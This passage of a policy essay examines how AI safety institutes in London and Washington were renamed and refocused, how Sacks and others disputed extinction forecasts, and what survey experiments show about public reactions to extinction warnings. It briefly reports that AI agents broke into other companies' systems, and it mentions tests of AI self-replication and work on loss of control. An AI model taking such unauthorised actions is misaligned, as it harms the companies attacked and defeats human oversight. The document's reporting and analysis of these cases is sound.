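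Work on catastrophic misuse continued. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks first among the risks the institute would study, ahead of fraud and child abuse. Loss of control was not on his list, but unlike bias, it remained part of the institute's work. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, which tests for the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. In June 2026 the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page described its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That is broad enough to include loss of control, and the word "security" appears only in the institute's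 name.

Kyle sounded sceptical in the speech that announced the new name, saying that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he then said that none of AI's benefits were possible without mitigating its risks. He still funded tests of the dangers that the doomsayers warn about.

Legislation fared worse than testing. Before renaming the institute, the British government had promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that build the most powerful systems, but by the autumn of 2026 it had not introduced such a bill. The new name may have contributed, but so may the government's hopes for economic growth and its wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

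### Washington: testing for "demonstrable risks"

The Biden administration had set up the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had done little to limit them, since companies had shared their models with it voluntarily.

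Lutnick's tasks for the centre included testing commercial AI systems, again by voluntary agreement. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The administration was hostile to AI regulation, yet it called these risks demonstrable a year after NetChoice had called much the same dangers "entirely theoretical" in the fight over SB 1047. Perhaps officials meant that a test can show whether a model helps someone to make a weapon, even if no attack has happened. If so, a catastrophic harm can be treated as a practical concern once somebody knows how to measure a step towards it.

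Other tasks on the list had little to do with safety. The centre was to compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The list omitted two of the institute's original tasks, which were to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content and to help researchers address AI's known impacts. It also did not mention loss of control or bias against particular groups.

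Observers disagreed about what the change meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, MacKenzie wrote that the core mission was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a shift away from reducing long-term risk and holding companies publicly accountable, and towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

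The published work supports both of them in part. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In September 2025 the renamed centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which measured, among other things, how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. That was a new priority and fitted Lutnick's list.

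Research on chemical misuse continued, however. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre and released in October 2026. (CAISSI is the centre's latest name.) The questions concern ordinary procedures that could also serve a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified the potential for harm. The partnership began in February 2025, before Lutnick renamed the institute.

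| | London | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | February 2025 | June 2025 |
| Government | Labour, in office for seven months under the old name | Trump administration, in office since January |
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Continued | Continued |
| Loss of control | Not on the official list, but research continued | Not on the official list |
| Bias against groups of people | Excluded | Not on the official list |
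| Crime against individuals | Expanded, especially child abuse and fraud | Not on the official list |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a stated priority | Expanded |

The British and American governments kept or expanded work on weapons, crime and foreign adversaries, where few voters object to state action, and dropped work that had become part of an argument about political correctness and free speech. How soon a harm will come does not explain these choices. The British government excluded biased algorithms, the textbook near-term harm, by name while keeping pandemics and chemical weapons, so near-term harms are not always the safer frame with governments. But it also expanded work on child abuse images, another near-term harm.

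Vance's phrase "ideological bias" illustrates this. The administration was still interested in biased AI, but it worried about models that leaned to the left, whereas the researchers who studied bias had mostly worried about models that treated women or minorities unfairly.

### A third name under the same president

The 2025 change in Washington followed a change of government, so we can't tell from it what effect the name itself had. A later change of name allows a better comparison. In September 2026 Trump decided to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and he required federal agencies to do the same by executive order. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By 30 September, NIST's web page on AI, first published in 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. In *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator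 himself'*, Dinner (2026) used internal documents and recordings to show that NASA's leaders pressed staff to make the change quickly.

"Superintelligence" had been a favourite term of people who feared such systems. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump applied it to AI as a whole and called the warnings a "hoax". A government's vocabulary evidently does not reliably show which forecasts it believes.

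The centre was already in trouble under its previous name, and the renaming cannot have caused those earlier problems. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) says that the centre hired and fired a director within days in April, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

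In the autumn the White House moved to bring the centre under closer control. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, and that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the centre. Some critics interviewed by the Associated Press feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money.

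Meanwhile, outsiders had less and less information to judge it by. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that in August the administration had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but had not published it.

To show that a label changed how people received safety work, we would need to find people who opposed an institute under one name and supported the same work under another. The official statements identify no such people. MacKenzie's account suggests a weaker effect, that "standards and innovation" made it easier for Republicans to keep a body they might otherwise have abolished. That is plausible, but the new name did not bring the centre a large budget or a lasting director. The London renaming is somewhat better evidence, because the party in power stayed the same. But the government announced the name together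 with a new team and a growth strategy, weeks after power had changed hands in Washington.

### Sacks and the predictions that "failed"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued more directly from doubt about the forecasts. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main point was that fear of one dominant AI model now looked far-fetched. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the whole post.

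According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the evidence pointed the other way. The best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. Open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. AI also could not set its own objectives, and people had to prompt it and check its output. He concluded that power would stay dispersed, and that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". (Like Vance, he doubted a leading near-term harm along with the catastrophic one.)

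Sacks's evidence bears on one mechanism, a single system that outgrows all the others. It is weak evidence about misuse, since a terrorist doesn't need the only powerful model, and cheap open models that are nearly as good as the best would help him. It also could not refute forecasts whose dates had not arrived, such as the AI 2027 scenario, which put the take-off in 2027. Sacks acknowledged that the situation "could change".

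He praised "strong improvement" in the leading models and did not say that progress had stalled. Others made the stronger claim in the same month. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport asked whether AI was about as good as it would be for a while, and quoted Gary Marcus calling GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written confidently about AGI in January, now said the term wasn't useful.

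Several writers replied that people were judging progress by one disappointing launch. In *GPT-5*, thezvi quoted Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and thought the best models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Ball's view is useful because he rejected the claim of a slowdown even though he did not want heavy regulation. In *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, Transformer warned that a bad launch can mislead policymakers, who learn how fast AI is moving largely from the products that companies release.

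Later events made the claim of a stall look wrong. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their own AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower development. Slowing development would have little point if the technology had stopped improving. The break-ins also weaken Sacks's assurance that AI does only what people prompt it to do, though they don't show that the agents had chosen their own goals. His prediction about competition was more accurate, since several American companies were still overtaking one another.

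Sacks also made an argument that didn't depend on the forecasts being wrong. In January 2026, he warned that pessimism could cause the United States to lose the AI race with China (Fortune, 2026). Someone who thought catastrophe fairly likely might still accept this argument if she feared Chinese dominance more.

### Overriding the states

The House of Representatives voted to override state AI laws such as SB 53 before Sacks wrote the post that might seem to justify doing so. In May 2025 it passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Sacks wrote his post more than five weeks later, and he did not mention state laws in it.

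Sacks's fear of central control is the more likely connection. In the post, he called a "marriage of corporate and state power" the most likely bad outcome, and expected governments to use companies' trust and safety teams for censorship. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* applies this fear to the states, though it summarises partisan arguments and is a weak source for Sacks's own reasoning. In its account of the Republican case, state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" force companies to distort their models' output, and a single federal standard would prevent this. On this view, the state laws are harmful in themselves, even if the doomers are right, and doubt about catastrophe only removes a reason to tolerate them.

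In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and instructing Sacks and a colleague to propose a federal law that would override them. In the order he criticised Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law by name, but said the proposal should leave state child safety laws alone. Both kinds of law deal with near-term harms. In 2026 the dispute returned to Congress.

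Solution aversion would explain much of this. Sacks strongly disliked the remedy, which he associated with censorship, and that would give him a motive to find the forecasts unconvincing. This explanation cannot be confirmed from public statements.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Officials also questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. In Paris, Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent (Dailymotion clip). In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by getting rules its smaller rivals can't afford. The next month he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) described as an alleged $1 billion plot by billionaires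 in the effective altruism movement.

The suspicion has some merit. Safety rules have fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which required little that it wasn't already doing. But if warnings of catastrophe were mainly a way to obtain favourable rules, the large companies should have supported SB 1047, and OpenAI opposed it. Both Californian bills also spared small developers most of the burden, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of crushing them. Evidence that donors paid for warnings about AI would not show that public distrust was manufactured, because people might have distrusted AI without the warnings.

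In August 2026 Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is a fair answer to the complaint about bureaucracy but not to the charge of regulatory capture, since an established company may thrive because regulation keeps competitors out.

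Critics who want more regulation share some of the suspicion. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the companies' constant claims that AGI is months away are "tilting the scales" in debates about AI's effects on society. Sacks saw distrust of the companies' warnings as a reason to leave the industry alone, while AI Now sees it as a reason to challenge the industry's plans.

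## Experiments in which people read about extinction risk

Survey experiments can show how people react to a warning of catastrophe because researchers choose at random who reads it, whereas a government that renames an institute usually changes other things too. Such warnings might draw concern away from present harms, or they might turn people who doubt the forecasts against safety measures. Researchers have tested the first possibility directly but have hardly tested the second.

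### The distraction hypothesis

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms became prominent in 2023. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords similarly said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

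The claim is easiest to test as a claim about individual readers. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people recruited online and balanced for gender and political ideology. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

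The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one of three topics: existential threats, immediate harms or AI's benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment was meant to measure AI's "capability", but participants were asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which mixes what AI will do with what it could do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and in the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

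The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for this. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
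| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

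Headlines about extinction risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of six of the seven immediate risks also rose slightly, and the only significant change among the seven was an increase. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which came very close to significance. That result deserves some weight, but the third experiment deserves more because it was larger and its participants rated every statement about immediate risks, while those in the second rated one picked at random. Based on the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the third experiment's 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. Chance is the simplest explanation for the difference,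 though half the participants in the second experiment were British, and Britons may have reacted differently.

Hoes and Gilardi also report that people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The ratings support a narrower conclusion, that participants thought immediate harms more likely. This is to be expected, because the question covered the next ten years and some of those harms are already happening. Participants gave existential and immediate risks about the same score for impact. Taken literally, they thought a threat to humanity's existence was about as significant as biased algorithms or lost jobs. Many of them probably gave any serious problem a high score, which left no higher score for extinction.

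### What one survey can't settle

In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones. Hoes is right to include "automatically", because the experiments make it unlikely that reading about extinction alone makes people care less about bias or job losses, but distraction could still happen in ways they did not test.

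A newspaper has limited space, so a story about extinction may displace one about a faulty welfare algorithm. The experiments did not test this effect, because the comparison group read no headlines for the catastrophic ones to displace. Repeated exposure may also matter. Participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey, so the experiments could not measure the effect of years of such coverage, or whether the small rise in concern about catastrophe lasted a week.

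The content of the message could also matter. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* doubts the distraction argument but allows that some distraction could follow if people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms. Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophic headlines were all about existential threats, which is a different message from one that also calls worrying about bias a waste of time.

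The experiments also didn't test effects on the attention of researchers, funders and legislators, which is what many critics have in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, discusses the experiments' result alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Both can be right, since voters may care as much as ever about biased hiring software while officials focus on something else. Officials' attention may also matter more than the public's. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public isn't paying much attention to.

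The evidence about institutions is mixed, and none of it is experimental. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. That fits the distraction hypothesis, although the organisers explained that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, does not fit the hypothesis, because the order covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models.

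Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023, a few months after a much-publicised statement on extinction by AI scientists and executives, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. These donors might have given more if nobody had mentioned extinction, so the figures rule out only the crudest version of the claim, in which funders abandon present harms for extinction risk.

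Only 3% of researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk as their main concern, which suggests that talk of extinction had not captured their attention by 2024.

Arvind Narayanan, a sceptic and co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", has given up the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong about it and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered individuals' opinions separately from the influence of rival advocacy groups on policy, and thought the worry had not been borne out in either case. In his view, safety advocates and ethics advocates had often benefited from each other's efforts, as with Biden's order, despite being unwilling to work together.

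### Fear, hope and support for regulation

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student ran an experiment that measured both concern about catastrophe and support for safety measures. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. One article covered only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

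The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers gave existential risk the highest score, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave it the lowest score was a third of the control group's. The article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

Participants said whether they thought a federal agency should regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. The hopeful article increased it most, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so they don't show that hope is more persuasive than fear. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support the agency. The hopeful article caused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this because readers found it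 more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work.

In the expected-benefit calculation at the start, a frightening article raises readers' estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and a hopeful one can raise the share of the danger they expect a rule to remove. A hopeful article may therefore have more influence than a frightening one on a sceptic who doubts that anyone can do anything useful about AI risk now.

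These results call for caution because the student wrote one article for each emotion, and the articles differed in more than emotion. She also said that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She observed that Republicans already thought the risk was higher but were less supportive of regulation, so belief in the risk and support for regulation have to be measured separately.

A larger experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, compared good news about AI with bad. About 3,000 Americans took part in May 2024. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read a parallel article on how AI would harm the same areas. It warned, for example, that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. A control group read only a one-sentence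 definition of AI.

On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits raised support for development by 0.24 but had no significant effect on views of regulation.

As a side effect, the article on risks lowered readers' confidence, by 0.22 points, that science solves problems rather than creating new ones. It also raised their agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI applications.

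We can't tell from this experiment whether a catastrophic frame works better or worse than a near-term one, because its article on risks dealt mainly with near-term harms and nobody read a separate one about extinction. Comparing it with the Oxford experiment wouldn't help, since the articles and questions were different. Hoes and Gilardi showed people both kinds of headline and, in their second experiment, measured support for AI policies, but the main text of their article includes no results for policy support.

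Message length also seems to matter. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested how short texts and pictures affected support for developing, funding and banning AI. Their negative text was a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such text and 59% of those who read a positive sentence.

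### How far an hour of argument moves people

Headlines and short articles give readers little argument to assess. At Harvard University on 11 March 2026, an audience spent about an hour hearing the case for extinction risk. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk on the book. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

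Participants chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the range around 50% to the range around 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) kept the same answer, 33% raised it and 7% lowered it.

The people who knew least about the subject moved the most:

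| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers had the most to learn, so we would expect this pattern if the arguments themselves persuaded people. But newcomers may also be more inclined to defer to a confident speaker. Two people account for the fall among the experts. Participants also became more confident in their estimates, newcomers most of all.

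There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from answering the same questions twice, an hour apart, in a room with a speaker who plainly hoped for higher numbers. Soares was also one of the two people who reported the results. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title, and 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only about six of the 89 did not agree before the talk, and about four did not agree afterwards.

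About 38 participants began with estimates below 40%, and Kestin and Soares found that a person's starting estimate did not significantly predict whether it changed. If the talk had made doubters more sceptical, we would expect some sign of it here. But the survey could easily have missed such an effect, because the sample was small and anyone who started in the lowest range could not go lower. The survey did not ask about regulation or any other particular measure.

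The clearest fall in risk estimates came from a rougher test, an informal poll of about 570 Americans that AI Impacts describes in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument for the danger, and estimated again. In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them, and 12 made no change.

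The arguments in the first round had counterarguments listed underneath. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, 20% of participants raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%. The people in the first round had therefore probably found the counterarguments more convincing than the warning, rather than reacting against the warning itself.

Some of the change in participants' estimates was noise. As a check, the pollsters included a fake argument, that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and participants rated it among the most compelling. The appeal to expert opinion, in which experts were described as giving extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, was the least effective at raising estimates. The median participant had started at 11%, so many people found the lower expert figure reassuring. Sceptics who object to talk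 of extinction may underestimate how alarmed the public already is, at least when people are asked for a number in a survey.

### Have doubters turned against safety measures?

Doubters who read a warning might lower their estimates of the danger, find the warning irritating, or become less willing to support safety measures. The backlash that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warned of is the last of these. To detect it, researchers would have to compare support for a particular measure between doubters who had read a warning and doubters who had not.

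No published experiment seems to have done this. The table shows how close each study comes.

| Study | Did it ask about safety measures? | Did it report on people who began as doubters? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes, but the main text gives no results | No |
| Oxford experiment on fear and hope | Yes, a federal regulator and a pause | Not in the student's summary of her results |
| Experiment on articles about benefits or risks | Yes, federal regulation | No |
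| Kestin and Soares | Only whether AI risk should be a global priority | In part: starting estimates did not predict who changed |
| AI Impacts | No | No |

Researchers have not tested for a backlash among doubters, so one remains possible. In the two experiments that report views on regulation, warnings increased support on average, but support could still have fallen among a minority. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of readers were doubters and their support fell by 0.3 points while everyone else's rose by 0.43, average support would still rise by 0.21 points, the same increase as in the experiment on benefits and risks.

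That experiment might also have excluded some of the people most likely to react badly. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, which would include someone who saw the headline, decided it was scaremongering and clicked past. The control group had no article, so this rule removed nobody from it. The article groups ended with 829 and 877 people and the control group with 1,330, so the number removed may have been large.

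There are hints that any backlash is not strong. In the Oxford experiment, the frightening article greatly reduced the share of people who gave existential risk the lowest possible score. If such messages hardened doubters' views, we would expect that share to stay the same or grow. But this result is only about belief, and a person can move from "extremely low" to "low" while resenting the message and disliking the regulator more than before.

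The reading irritated at least one expert in Field's survey, who complained that it "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking" as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books. But that expert was objecting to a way of extrapolating technological progress, and the survey included no question about whether the passage had changed anyone's view of a safety measure.

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and then asked them to explain their answers. About 31% (roughly 330 people) disagreed. Of these, 36% said other problems were more important, 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups thought people would always control AI (9%) or stressed its benefits (9%). Only 3% mentioned science fiction, the association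 that Kasirzadeh expects to put lawmakers off.

In many of the explanations, people objected to the comparison rather than to caution about AI. One person thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". Another did not believe that AI posed an extinction risk but wanted it "carefully used and monitored". Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI to other great threats might provoke a backlash, but adds that its data don't show whether this happens. Someone may reject the comparison without becoming less worried about AI.

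An adequate test would need more people than any of these experiments recruited. Researchers would need about 1,000 doubters who read the warning and 1,000 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.21-point fall in doubters' support on a seven-point scale. That fall would be the same size as the average rise in the experiment on benefits and risks, and the calculation assumes that answers have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Doubters made up 31% of the public in the Rethink Priorities survey, so testing one message on one measure would take about 6,600 participants, unless the researchers found the doubters first and recruited only them.

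## Message tests: which AI harms move people to act

Researchers have tested which AI harms get people to act, once in the United States and once in Britain, and human extinction came last both times. The tests support some campaigners' conclusion that they should stop leading with extinction, but less firmly than the rankings suggest.

### Choosing between messages

The American test comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of its authors, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI risk. The others work for the campaigning agency Blue State and for a think tank. In October 2025 the team showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

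They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most compelling and the least compelling. That makes 63,780 showings in all, or about 3,540 for each message. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of showings. With 1,100 "most" choices and 700 "least" choices (invented figures), the score would be

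(1,100 − 700) / 3,540 ≈ +0.11

on a scale from −1 to +1. The paper gives no formula for its message scores, but its authors also treat a score of zero as meaning that people picked a message as best and worst about equally often.

Asking people to pick the best and worst of four messages stops them from giving everything a top rating, which may be what Hoes and Gilardi's participants did when they rated extinction and immediate harms as about equally significant. It is also efficient, because the two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons between the messages.

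| Theme | Overall result | Differences within the theme or between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Especially strong among people over 65 |
| Children | High | Its three messages did about equally well; strong among women and people over 65 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Low | Did better among people aged 25–34 |
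| Mental health | Low | One unpopular message pulled down the average |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of six among people aged 18–24 |

According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in all demographic groups, but it did not do worst among the youngest adults. It was worst or second worst in most of the other groups.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality or mental health, which are harms that people can already see. The authors suspect that current worries about global security raised the score. Still, the result doesn't fit the usual reading of the test, that Americans ignore catastrophic frames in general. A conservative who doubts that AI will ever escape human control might still respond to a message about terrorists using it.

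MaxDiff scores also only compare messages with each other. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages average zero whether all of them would move people to act or none would. To learn whether an extinction message works better than saying nothing, the researchers would have needed a group that saw no message. Their conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public" therefore goes beyond their evidence.

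The test also did not measure action, since respondents only judged which messages would move them. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health would have averaged zero without its one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Better-worded messages about extinction might also have scored higher.

The authors already favoured the strategy they say the test validates, which is a reason for caution. But they also write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish for the extinction message to rank last.

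### Why extinction might leave people cold

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they meet one. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The authors acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these explanations applies to AI.

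Avoidance of death is the least convincing of the three explanations. The authors found that the most engaging stories were about teenagers' suicides linked to chatbots, a subject that reminds parents of death more forcefully than most. Online searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 after the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine became news, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose with them. A lack of personal reference points explains this better, since any parent can imagine losing a child.

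The 1983 film *The Day After* is also hard to square with this explanation, because it affected American opinion on nuclear weapons although no viewer had lived through a nuclear war. The authors reply that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many could remember the Second World War. If they are right, extinction messages could become more effective after incidents in which AI systems escaped control, which would give people the reference point they now lack.

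### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran its own test in March 2026. *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025), a funding proposal by its director, had described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who want stronger AI rules and the few who campaign for them. Nadel planned a test with eight conditions, in which separate groups would read texts about different harms. He would record both what people said they would do and whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign.

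The 2026 LessWrong essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports a randomised, pre-registered trial of 3,467 British adults. On a willingness-to-act index with a maximum of 100, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

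The essay does not explain how the lab calculated the index. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the best-performing harm at 100 and scaled the others to it. Extinction performed worst but did not score 0, so the zero point can't be the worst-performing harm. It may be a group that read about no harm, or the index may average several measures, with extinction last on most but not all of them.

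The index ranks the harms but does not show whether the choice of harm makes much difference. Nor does a score of 14 mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. Suppose people rated their willingness from 1 to 7, and those who read nothing averaged 3.00. Averages of 3.50 after a text on the environment, 3.29 after one on jobs and 3.07 after one on extinction would give scores of 100, 58 and 14. Averages of 3.050, 3.029 and 3.007 would give the same scores, though those differences are too small to matter to a campaigner.

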